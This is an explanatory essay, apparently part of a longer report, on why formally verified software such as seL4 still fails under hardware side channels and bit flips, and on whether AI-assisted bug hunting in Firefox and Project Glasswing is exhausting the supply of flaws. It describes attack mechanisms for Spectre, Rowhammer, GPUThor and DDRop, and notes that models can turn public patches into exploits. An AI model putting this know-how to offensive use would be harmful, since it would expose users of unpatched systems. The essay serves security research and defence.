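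The kernel's small size, which made the proof possible, also makes it hard to use. seL4 comes with no file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". People need years to learn how to design a fast and flexible system on top of it. Most successful products came from companies that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several UNSW graduates. Even so, the Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its mass-produced electric cars since 2024, and Heiser reports that it runs in national security systems.

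Heiser's remedy is a layer of ready-made parts. His group's LionsOS, an operating system for devices such as payment terminals, consists of small modules that seL4 isolates from one another, most of them under 500 lines. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. If LionsOS has no driver of its own for a device, it can run the Linux one inside a virtual machine. The Linux driver is no more trustworthy there, but it can't damage the rest of the system if the hardware restricts the device's access to memory.

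Early experiments suggest that automatic tools can verify modules of this size one at a time, which is the favourable case in Heiser's calculation about modules. seL4 stops an error in one module from overwriting another's data, so a verifier can verify each module separately as long as it also checks the messages between them. Nobody has yet verified a complete LionsOS system, with its drivers and applications.

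Rules and customers are also obstacles. June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft, found that a draft European security standard for operating systems didn't mention formal verification. Under that draft, the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to supply weaker evidence, for instance by running a tool to look for memory errors the proof had already ruled out. The drafters accepted three additions from her, but they haven't finished the standard. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, blames the formal verification field more than the regulators. He cites a history of promising too much, tools that are painful to use, and researchers who stay in the lab when customers need help with systems that keep changing.

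## Hardware that leaks or misbehaves beneath correct software

seL4's model of the processor leaves out timing, and most other software proofs have the same gap. They describe the processor by its *instruction set*, the published list of its instructions and what each one does to registers and memory. A program and an instruction set together make a finite model, which a verifier can in principle search.

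A program's state is its memory and registers, but the chip running it contains more than that. It has *caches*, small fast stores that keep copies of recently used memory, and *predictors*, tables of what programs did earlier, which the processor uses to guess what they will do next. It also has voltages, a temperature and electric charges that slowly leak away. Any of these can become a *side channel*, an unintended path by which a system reveals information, and some can change the program's data.

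### Secrets revealed by timing

Suppose the caterer's staff open the coffee machine with a four-digit code. The program compares the digits one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so a refusal takes slightly longer when the first digit is right. A guest who can measure the difference needs at most ten tries for each digit, or 40 in all, instead of up to 10,000. The program still meets its specification, and every wrong code gets the same refusal. You could prove that a refusal reveals only that the guess was wrong, and the proof would be valid in any model that ignores timing.

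Caches cause the same problem between programs that share a processor, even if neither program contains such a mistake. Reading from a cache is much faster than reading from main memory, and programs that share a cache push out each other's data. A program can therefore time its own reads to learn which parts of the cache another program used (Liang 2025, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*). It never accesses the other program's memory, so the kernel has no forbidden access to block.

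Leaks like these break seL4's assumption that its hardware model is complete. According to the seL4 Foundation, only the confidentiality proof depends on that assumption. A timing leak alone doesn't let anyone change data or crash the kernel.

Cryptographers respond with *constant-time code*, in which a secret never affects which instructions run or which addresses the program reads. The coffee machine would compare all four digits every time, which takes almost no extra time. Other programs can become much slower. To hide which table entry it uses, for example, a program may have to read the whole table. Developers therefore use the technique mainly for cryptography. Compilers can also undo it, since compiled code that stops early gives the same answers sooner. In 2020 Gilles Barthe and colleagues proved that a modified version of CompCert preserves the constant-time property.

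Constant-time code relies on the processor taking the same time whatever values it handles. Two discoveries showed that this is not always true. Hertzbleed, published in 2022, exploits the way processors slow down when they draw too much power. Power draw depends slightly on the data, so the data can affect how long a computation takes. Switching off the automatic speed changes stops the leak but slows the computer, and Intel and AMD instead advised developers of cryptographic software to adapt their code. GoFetch, from 2024, exploits a unit in Apple's chips that fetches data before a program requests it. The unit treated values that looked like memory addresses as addresses, which left traces of secret values in the cache. Programs can switch the unit off on the M3 chip but not on the M1 or M2.

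### Work that the processor abandons

Suppose the theatre's booking program lets a customer ask whether seat i is free. It checks that i is less than n, then reads slot i of the seating plan. A simple proof shows that it never reads the staff list just past the end of the plan.

Checking i may take a while if n isn't in the cache, and the processor doesn't wait. If earlier requests were all in range, it predicts that this one is too and reads the slot. When the check fails, the processor discards the result and restores the registers, so the program behaves exactly as the proof requires. But the discarded work has already changed the cache in a way that can depend on the contents of the staff list, and timing can then reveal those contents.

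This is *Spectre*, which researchers published in January 2018 together with a related flaw, *Meltdown*. Proofs about programs assume that only the steps a program takes have effects, and Spectre breaks that assumption. Safe Rust is no protection by itself, because the processor can predict the outcome of Rust's range checks in the same way. Meltdown broke the assumption that the processor's memory protection hides the kernel's data. On most Intel chips of the time, the processor could read kernel memory that the program had no right to see during work it later abandoned.

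Developers fixed Meltdown in software by removing nearly all of the kernel's memory from each program's address space. Early estimates put the slowdown between 5% and 30%, with the largest slowdowns in programs that call the kernel often. Later chips don't have the flaw, so they don't need the software fix.

Spectre has been harder to fix, because prediction is a large part of what makes processors fast. Programmers can protect an individual range check by making the processor wait there. The second variant of Spectre concerns jumps whose destination the processor has to predict, and every operating system kernel is full of them. Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, recount how the repairs for it have fared:

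| Repair | What researchers found later |
|---|---|
| Replace the risky jumps with a safer sequence of instructions | Retbleed (2022) got round it on Intel and AMD chips |
| AMD: send every return from a function through one protected place | Inception (2023) got round it |
| AMD: clean the prediction just before every return | TONTOU (2026) got round it on an older AMD chip |
| Intel: keep the kernel's predictions separate from other programs' | Branch History Injection (2022) and Branch Privilege Injection (2025) got round it |
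| Intel: clear or isolate the record of past jumps on entering the kernel | Training Solo (2025) got round it, and TONTOU caused wrong predictions despite it |

Each repair also slows the processor. The patches for Retbleed slowed AMD processors by 14% and Intel processors by 39% in tests by the researchers who found the flaw.

Trujillo and Yan found a different timing problem. The defences wipe or isolate the predictor a little before the processor uses it. Computers constantly pause to handle timers and network traffic, and a pause in that gap can make the predictor unsafe again. On a current Linux system with an AMD Zen 2 processor, the researchers read protected memory at about five bytes a second and found the file of hashed passwords in five of ten attempts. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that a newer Intel protection worked on one generation of chips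 and failed on another. Preventing pauses during the gap would probably slow computers too much to be practical.

The manufacturers disagreed about whether this needed fixing. AMD released a patch. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) refers to existing guidance, and Intel plans no further guidance because it had not observed a complete attack on its processors in the real world. Arm told the researchers that it does not actively protect against this type of leakage. These answers are defensible because the leak is slow, at five bytes a second, and the attacker must already be running code on the machine. But a buyer who wanted to prove something about the chip would first have to find out what its maker considers a fault.

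Researchers were still finding such flaws in 2025 and 2026, so the list is probably not finished. *Training Solo*, by the Amsterdam security group VUSec, showed that even perfect isolation between programs and the kernel is not enough, because an attacker can make the kernel's own activity mislead the predictor. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) demonstrated a leak across the same boundary with every Spectre defence switched on. In September 2026 VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors (Kovacs 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). It targets the compilers that browsers and other software use to turn scripts into machine code as they run. Firefox needs such a compiler, so Mozilla could remove every defect from Firefox's source code and still depend on the processor to keep one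 site's data from another's scripts.

Newer designs are also vulnerable. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that tested processors from SiFive and T-Head were open to all the major variants. On one of them, researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes a second. Defences written for Intel and Arm chips don't carry over directly. seL4 has its full set of proofs for 64-bit RISC-V, but their validity doesn't depend on how aggressively the chip predicts.

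Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, from MIT and AMD, criticise the repairs as too specific to the attack and chip that prompted each one. They argue that all of these attacks succeed only if the abandoned work can reach a secret. Their proposed software defences try to prevent that on any processor. This seems a better plan than fixing predictors one at a time, though it still depends on knowing where the secrets are.

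### Memory that changes when nobody writes to it

Main memory stores each bit as a charge in a cell. The charges leak, so the memory refreshes them many times a second. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that if a program reads one row of cells often enough between refreshes, bits in neighbouring rows can flip. They called this effect *Rowhammer*.

A bit flip in memory undermines a proof more than a timing leak does, because it can break integrity and functional correctness as well as confidentiality. Every proof about a program assumes that memory keeps the last value written to it. An invariant argument covers only changes made by the program's own steps, so it does not cover the flip. If the bit belongs to the kernel's records of who may access what, an attacker who flips it gains access that the code did not allow.

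One remedy for Rowhammer is to refresh the memory more often, but this slows the computer. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google got past the built-in protections of all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 memory modules they tested. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the bit flips but slowed a standard set of programs by 8.4%. In *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (in Russian), Antipov (2026) reports that AMD also slowed DDR5 memory in 2026 as a precaution against Rowhammer, and that ordinary users had felt the effects although no real incidents were known.

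Another remedy is *error-correcting memory*, which stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. Typical versions can repair one flipped bit and detect two. In July 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto caused flips in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, and a single flip cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which could slow AI work by up to 10%. It repeated the advice for a year, according to Amir's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). Then an attack called GPUThor defeated the error correction on Nvidia workstation cards. Открытые системы's *GPUThor угрожает системам с графическими процессорами Nvidia* (2026) reports that this attack also came from Toronto. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the researchers then gained full control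 of the computer that contained the card.

A lasting repair probably needs new memory chips. In 2024 JEDEC, which sets the industry's standards, added a scheme to DDR5 in which the memory counts how often each row is activated and signals for a pause to refresh the neighbouring rows. An update can't add these counters to existing modules.

### Contracts between software and chips

Arm's reply to Trujillo and Yan illustrates a gap in instruction set specifications, which define the results of instructions but rarely what an observer might learn from them. In 2021 Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed *hardware-software contracts* to fill this gap. A contract specifies what each instruction may reveal, such as the address it reads or the direction a branch takes, and whether instructions that the processor runs speculatively and then discards may reveal the same.

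Under the contract, programmers prove that nothing the chip is allowed to reveal depends on a secret, and chip designers prove that the chip reveals nothing more. The booking program's range check would pass as it stands under a contract that ignores abandoned work, but if the contract included that work, the programmer would have to add a barrier. A contract is an attempt to write down beforehand the rule that connects the two proofs. Nobody had written down such a rule for Wi-Fi, which is why its two correct proofs left a gap.

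Outsiders who don't have a chip's design can only test the chip against a contract. Microsoft's Revizor runs random programs on a processor and looks for leaks that the contract doesn't allow, much as Csmith looked for compiler errors. Researchers from Microsoft and ETH Zurich used this approach to find a new group of leaks in AMD processors, which AMD disclosed in July 2025. Such tests can reveal violations of the contract, but passing any number of them doesn't prove that a processor has none.

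A proof is possible when the processor's design is available. Manufacturers have verified parts of their processors since 1994, when an error in the Pentium's division unit cost Intel $475 million. In 2023 Zilong Wang and colleagues proved that several small open-source RISC-V processors satisfy leakage contracts. Laptop chips, which work on hundreds of instructions at once, are far more complex, and checking them runs into the same explosion of combinations as checking software. A verified design also doesn't guarantee how the finished chip behaves physically. Rowhammer, for example, can occur in memory whose logical design is correct.

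### Time protection for seL4

Operating systems separate programs in memory, and Ge (2018) argued in *Time Protection* that they should also separate programs in time. She built a version of seL4 that does this and tested it on Arm and x86 processors.

Imagine two cloud customers, Anna and Ben, whose programs take turns on one processor core. Anna must not be able to learn anything about Ben's work from how fast her own program runs. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, lists what the kernel has to do:

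- It *partitions* the large cache outside the core. The cache chooses where to keep data by looking at the memory address, so the kernel can give Anna and Ben pages of memory that never land in the same part.
- It *flushes* everything inside the core, including the small caches and the predictors, whenever it switches between them. It resets these to fixed contents, because it can't divide them up by address.
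- It *pads* the switch to a fixed length. Flushing takes longer if Ben has changed a lot of data, so Anna could otherwise learn something from the delay. If flushing takes between 10 and 40 microseconds, say, the kernel always waits the full 40.

Liang calls the performance loss minimal. Ge's version hid most activity on the chips she tested, but those chips had no way to reset everything. Nils Wistoff and colleagues therefore added to an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction, fence.t, that clears the remaining state in the core. According to Liang, seL4 with this instruction eliminates all known timing channels of this type.

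Nobody can write down exactly how long each instruction takes on a modern processor, but *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof of time protection doesn't need those figures, as long as the hardware satisfies a contract. If Ben can't influence any of the hardware state that affects Anna's timing, her program takes equally long whatever he does, so the proof doesn't have to establish how long that is.

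In 2023 Sison and colleagues defined success precisely. Whatever one domain does (domains are seL4's groups of programs that take turns), the system must look the same to every other domain, down to the exact time on the clock. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) then builds on seL4's existing confidentiality proofs, which already cover domains with fixed turns. Liang explains that this leaves one main claim to prove, that the kernel itself touches only memory in the current domain's share. Partitioning doesn't guarantee this, because the kernel can read any address and might leave traces in Anna's part of the cache while working for Ben.

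That claim has been awkward to prove. The first method recorded every address the kernel touched, so functions that had previously changed nothing now changed the record, and large parts of the existing proofs stopped working. The new method changes no state, because it gives each domain a fixed set of permitted addresses and checks each access against it. In November 2025 Liang showed how to carry these checks down to the C code, for a small part of the kernel and assuming some facts that others still have to prove. By July 2026 Sison had reported that the proof for the abstract specification was in progress. seL4 therefore has time protection that works in experiments, a definition of what it should achieve and an incomplete proof. AI agents have done well at repairing thousands of broken lemmas on xv6, so they may help finish the seL4 proof sooner.

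Even the finished proof would cover only domains that never communicate. Real systems need to pass messages, and Sison considers the simplest case, where Anna may send data to Ben but must learn nothing from him. If they share a page of memory, Ben's reads can change the cache in ways Anna can detect. Copying the data through separate memory is slow, and reserving part of the cache for it wastes space. Clearing the right part of an ordinary cache by loading other data over it still leaks, and nobody could verify this method without knowing how the cache chooses what to discard.

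Sison's group has turned to a research RISC-V chip whose cache the kernel can divide and selectively flush. Chip makers would have to provide such a cache, an instruction like fence.t, and a public contract covering both. Commercial processors mostly lack these features, and proofs about seL4 cannot add them.

### Whether a more detailed model would be enough

Caches and predictors are finite memories, so adding their contents to the program's state makes it decidable again, for the larger model, whether the machine can leak. Checking every state individually would be infeasible, but time protection may make that unnecessary. A verifier can group the hidden state into what the kernel partitions and what it flushes, and ignore the details.

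Physical effects are harder to include in a model, though not impossible. Whether a particular bit flips depends on its charge, the temperature and small manufacturing differences, none of which is limited to a finite set of values. A cautious model can instead assume that any bit near a row may flip once a program has activated the row more than a set number of times between refreshes. A verifier could then prove that a counter always triggers a refresh before the row passes that limit. The proof would apply to real memory only if the limit is low enough, and engineers have to find it by measurement. In 2014, Kim and colleagues needed 139,000 activations to flip a bit. By 2020, researchers had found memory that needed fewer than 5,000.

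A model of the hardware doesn't have to be exact, but its list of effects has to be complete, and nobody has known how to establish that it is. The designers of 2017's processors understood caches and branch prediction well but had not seen that the two could be combined to read secrets. The Hertzbleed attack worked against code whose programmers had carefully followed the rules for constant-time code.

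Davidad thinks the list could be completed, at least for signals that leave a machine. Information has to cross the surface around the hardware to escape, and signals weaken with distance, so he considers it physically possible to list the ways out and mask them with noise. His design surrounds the processor with noise generators and with sensors that permanently disable it if someone tampers with it. He calls protection against electromagnetic and physical attacks "less clearly possible" than secure software. He divides the problem into six smaller ones and says some of them remain unsolved.

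His argument about surfaces is reasonable, but it concerns attackers outside the machine. In a cloud data centre or a browser, the attacker's program already runs on the same chip. Noise obscures a signal without removing it. If random noise is ten times as strong as the signal, averaging a hundred measurements reduces it to about the signal's strength. A designer therefore also has to limit how often anyone can repeat the measurement, for instance by changing keys.

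A recent attack on cloud servers suggests how much such a perimeter would have to enclose. In *confidential computing*, the processor encrypts a customer's memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that somebody with access to the server can fit between processor and memory in minutes. The device blocks selected writes, leaving the old data in place. Those data still decrypt normally, because the encryption on these Intel and AMD systems doesn't show whether data are current. On Intel's version, the researchers could also forge the evidence that a customer's system is trustworthy. The attack requires no flaw in the customer's software. Like Rowhammer, it breaks the assumption that memory returns what a program last wrote. Fixing this in the encryption would mean adding a check that data are current,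 which the designers had left out.

The seL4 Foundation doesn't expect any model to be final. It says proofs about information flow "can never be absolute", and that people will always have to check some assumptions about the physical world by other means. Its example is a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory. Engineers can make such a change very unlikely to matter by using error correction or a second computer that repeats the work, and they can estimate the remaining risk from measurements. But that estimate is a failure rate, whereas the proof about the C code covers every input.

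## Whether AI is using up the supply of flaws

Very little software has a proof like seL4's. Other software could become permanently secure only if people found and fixed every flaw, which Holley expects to happen with Firefox. If the supply of flaws can run out, even improving searchers should eventually find fewer in the same code. Firefox is the best public test of this, because Mozilla has used a series of AI models to search the browser for flaws since February 2026 and publishes what it fixes.

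### Firefox since February 2026

Mozilla fixed 17 to 31 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025, according to its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison transcribed. It fixed 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

The rise began when Claude Opus 4.6 searched the browser, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which found the 271 vulnerabilities that Firefox 150 fixed in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 41 of the other 152 fixes that month to outside reports and 111 to bugs Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other AI models, and a third came from older methods such as fuzzing. AI therefore found roughly four in five of the bugs Mozilla fixed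 in April.

Mythos found twelve times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier search. The later search was more thorough, which makes the increase weaker evidence against a shrinking supply, though a shrinking supply should by itself have led to fewer finds. Between the two searches, Mozilla had built a system in which the model checks each suspected flaw by writing and running a test, and many copies work at once on different files. Opus 4.6 also found more flaws using this system than the 22 it had found originally. In May, Mozilla wrote that it was pleased with its progress but had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

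Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reported at the end of October that Mozilla had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla shipped 198 in that period of 2025, so the 2026 total was probably between 1,400 and 1,600. February, March and April account for 560 of these, which leaves about 140 to 170 a month from May to October. That is well under half of April's total, but still about seven times the 2025 rate.

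The decline may already have stopped. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities (Arghire 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Firefox 150 had only about 40 CVEs, but three of them covered 316 bugs. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug of this type (Braun and Kerschbaumer 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), and counted that way, Firefox 150 would have had about 350. Mozilla has also halved the time between releases, so 167 fixes in one release is about the same weekly pace as 350 was in April.

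The flaws have not become less serious either. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of the 167 (65%) as high severity. Mozilla gave the same rating to 180 of the 271 that Mythos found (66%). One release is weak evidence, since fixes come in bunches and some of the 167 flaws may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. But these figures don't suggest that the supply is close to running out.

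### What a shrinking supply would look like

A simple model helps to interpret such counts. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose a program has N hidden flaws and nobody adds any features, but each fix introduces r new flaws on average. Fixing the original N flaws creates rN more, and fixing those creates r²N. The total number of fixes is N + rN + r²N + …, which equals N/(1 − r) if r is below 1. With 1,000 flaws and one new flaw for every ten fixes, the developers need 1,111 fixes. With one for every two fixes they need 2,000, and with nine for every ten they need 10,000. If r is 1 they never finish, and if it is above 1 the number of flaws grows as they work.

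A finite number of flaws can therefore require an endless number of fixes. Careful developers who know their code probably keep r low. Holley's warning about code that outgrows human comprehension is relevant because people who don't understand a program are more likely to break one part while repairing another.

Real programs also gain flaws from new features. Suppose a browser has 1,000 hidden flaws, new code adds 20 a month, and its developers find and fix 2% of the hidden flaws each month. They fix 20 a month, so the total stays the same. Then an AI model lets them fix 40% of the hidden flaws each month. For simplicity, this example leaves out any flaws that the fixes introduce.

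| Month | Flaws fixed | Flaws still hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 620 |
| 2 | 248 | 392 |
| 3 | 157 | 255 |
| 4 | 102 | 173 |
| 7 | 38 | 77 |
| Eventually | 20 | 50 |

The number of hidden flaws levels off at the monthly inflow divided by the share removed each month, here 20/0.4 = 50. If each fix adds r new flaws, we also divide by 1 − r, so one new flaw for every ten fixes raises the level to about 56.

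In the end the developers fix 20 flaws a month, the same as before they had AI, because they can't keep fixing more flaws than arrive. But 95% of the hidden flaws are gone. A steady monthly count therefore indicates how fast new flaws arrive, but is almost no guide to how many remain. Firefox had at least several hundred hidden flaws in 2025, as became clear the following year, but its 20 or so fixes a month could also have come from a nearly clean browser.

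Fixes in Firefox have not followed the table's pattern since April. In the table, developers fix 38 flaws in the seventh month, about a tenth of their first month's total, whereas the fixes in Firefox 159 suggest a rate of hundreds a month. Better AI models may have found flaws that earlier ones missed. More people may also be looking, since Mozilla said reports from outsiders had risen sharply, and new code may be adding flaws faster than before.

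### Twenty years of OpenBSD

Researchers were looking for a decline in the rate at which people find flaws long before AI could help find them. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), examined public records of flaws and could not rule out that people find them at a constant rate in any given program. If so, finding and fixing flaws had done little to improve the software.

Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each of 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, to the version of the system that introduced it. This let them separate the flaws in the code at the start, whose number could not grow, from those added later.

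The old flaws made up 62% of the total, about the same as the share of code that had not changed. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the average gap between reports grew from about 20 days to 42. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period. But even in a system this carefully maintained, half of the old flaws that people found had survived for more than 2.6 years.

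This is the best historical evidence that the supply of flaws in a fixed body of code runs down. The 67.6% figure is less reliable, because only one of the seven statistical models Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data acceptably, and in its standard form that model has no upper limit on the number of flaws. By the study's figures, the rate of discovery would halve with about every 80 further flaws found but never reach zero, so it is hard to treat 67.6% as a share of a fixed total.

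Ozment and Schechter also point out that they couldn't measure how many people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were. Reports fall if flaws become scarce or if searchers lose interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found evidence of the second effect in Mozilla's software, where the number of vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people committing fixes.

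The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found dates from about 1999, so it was in the system for most of the study, and nobody reported it for another two decades. So the study measured how quickly people at the time were running out of flaws they could find.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code generally fell with time. The number per line of newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend, so today's developers don't reliably write safer code than their predecessors. In terms of the stock model, decades of experience helped remove existing flaws but did not clearly slow the addition of new ones.

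Their Firefox figures also show how measured lifetimes can mislead, because they cover only flaws that somebody has found and leave out the best-hidden ones. Half of the 1,630 Firefox flaws in their data had survived for less than 308 days, and none had lasted nine years, partly because the data began in 2011. Mozilla's 2026 search found one flaw that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

### Where a search stops

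Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, argues that AI searches stop finding flaws for a reason that has little to do with how many remain. When a model searches the same code again and again, its attempts begin to repeat one another. After that, extra runs add nothing, and the search is limited by the model's intelligence. He was responding to people who compare security with cryptocurrency mining, where enough attempts always solve the puzzle and whoever buys the most computing power wins.

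His example is the old OpenBSD flaw, which arises from three oversights that cause trouble only in combination. When he tested weaker models on it, they sometimes flagged one of the oversights, but he thinks they were only matching familiar patterns and didn't understand how the three fitted together. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they produced fewer false reports but still couldn't find the real problem. He concludes that those who get better models sooner will win in security.

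In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, a model has a 10% chance per run of finding each of 60 flaws, a 1% chance of finding each of another 30, and no chance of finding the last 10. It will have found about 79 flaws after 100 runs and 90 after 1,000, but still only 90 after a million. Somebody watching the results would see new discoveries stop and might reasonably conclude that the program had no flaws left.

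Not everybody accepts Antirez's account of the weaker models. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* points out that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Antirez would answer that a weak model can report the right piece of code for the wrong reason. Whoever is right about this flaw, we can learn from a search only about the flaws that the searcher is able to find.

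Testing whether the supply of flaws is running out requires running a stronger model on code that a weaker one has already searched thoroughly. In June, MTS identified the result of such a test as the one to watch for. Firefox comes closest to this test. The stronger model found many more flaws there, although Mozilla had improved its search system at the same time.

Holley was reassured that Mythos had found no flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If no harder flaws exist, a model that matches the best humans can eventually find every flaw. But we would see the same result if harder flaws existed and Mythos couldn't find them. Only repeated searches of the same code by later models can settle this.

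### Found, reported and still not fixed

Firefox is a single program with a large security team. Robert Graham, who writes the blog Errata Security, answered Schneier's old question about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense by suggesting that "vulns are sparse, but code is dense". Intense work on an important program such as Chrome can make its flaws rare, but the rest of the world writes so much software that it adds flaws faster than researchers remove them. Graham cites the price of attacks as evidence of progress. A way into an iPhone had come to cost about a million dollars, whereas fifteen years earlier Windows flaws were so common that the National Security Agency had no need to buy them.

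Geer makes a compatible argument in *A Rubicon*. He accepts the OpenBSD study's finding that stable code under stable oversight can be cleared of flaws over time. He adds that the software industry rewards rapid change, and that developers constantly reuse one another's code, so attackers often already know parts of a "new" program.

Public totals support Graham's picture of a very large supply. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 2026 total as of early November, which implies a total of roughly 88,000. A large total doesn't show that software has become worse, because a CVE records only that somebody has found a flaw. Braun and Kerschbaumer also warn that software companies don't have to publish entries for flaws they discover themselves.

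Finding a flaw improves security only if somebody then fixes it, and the record on fixing is much weaker. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026) reported that month that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them, which VulnCheck has been tracking.

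| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Most of the later ones come from VulnCheck, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the same count. In about two months, Anthropic reported 2,770 more flaws to maintainers, who fixed 15. At that pace, fixing the 4,866 would take more than fifty years.

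Many more flaws have been fixed than the ledger shows. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that the ledger covers only the reports Anthropic sends to open-source projects, and leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Mozilla made 271 fixes in a single release, more than the ledger's entire total. Anthropic also updates the ledger only occasionally, so some repairs may not appear in it yet.

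Not every finding is a flaw, either. By 2 November outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck doubts that rate and notes that curl's maintainers refused to accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a vulnerability, since a report can describe a real mistake in the code that breaks none of the project's security rules.

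Of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have used. This helps explain why a volunteer with a few free hours might leave most such reports for later. It is weaker evidence that the flaws are harmless, because attackers have had little time to use them and don't announce their attacks.

The duplicates may indicate how many flaws there are in total. Geer once asked whether we can count a program's flaws the way biologists count frogs in a pond. A biologist catches 100 frogs, marks them, lets them go and later catches another 100. If 50 of the second catch have marks, the pond holds about 200 frogs. If only two have marks, it holds about 5,000. Similarly, if independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, the supply is probably small.

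The number of duplicates probably rose from two to 1,654 more because Anthropic's reviewers have had time to sort through a backlog than because flaws are running out. Using duplicates to estimate the total number of flaws also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. AI models tend to notice the same flaws, so they will produce many duplicates and make the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any flaws that none of the models can find.

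### Old devices and new code

Shi and colleagues distinguish between the time until a developer releases a patch and the time until a particular user applies it, which can be far longer. Publishing a fix can increase the danger to users who haven't yet updated, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that a freely available model could already use published fixes this way before updates reached Firefox's users. Antipov reports that Mozilla has responded by updating the browser every week and keeping some tests that could reveal flaws private until the fix is out.

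Browsers update themselves, but many other devices never receive an update. In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier describes internet-connected cars, refrigerators, cameras and industrial equipment, much of it running old, poor-quality software. Many of these products have no security team, and some cannot be patched. Large organisations also delay updates on purpose, because an update that breaks a vital system may do more harm than the flaw it fixes. Finding every flaw in a device that is never updated would only reveal ways to attack it.

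AI also affects the number of new flaws. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that the programs AI produces on demand for individual users are generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models learned from insecure code and the users don't understand security. Newer models will have improved on this, but the quantity of code is growing too. The number of new flaws holds steady only if flaws per line fall by the same factor that output grows. If AI halves the flaws per line while developers write three times as much code, there will be 50% more new flaws.

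Schneier says that attackers usually can't examine a program that one person uses privately, and that its flaws disappear if the owner deletes it the next day. But he expects many of these programs to stay on networks for years, and some to end up in shared libraries where attackers can study them.

Developers can limit the inflow of new flaws by checking code as they write it. Mozilla said in May that it planned to have its models scan each change to Firefox as it arrives, and by October it was checking new changes. This catches flaws before users receive them and is probably easier than searching old code, because the model has to examine only the change and what it affects.

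Developers can also remove flaws without finding them. A program's *attack surface* is the part that an outsider can reach. When developers remove or switch off an unused feature, they also remove its hidden flaws from that surface. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic project to do this in 25 open-source programs. The researcher Halvar Flake said of the project, "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works".

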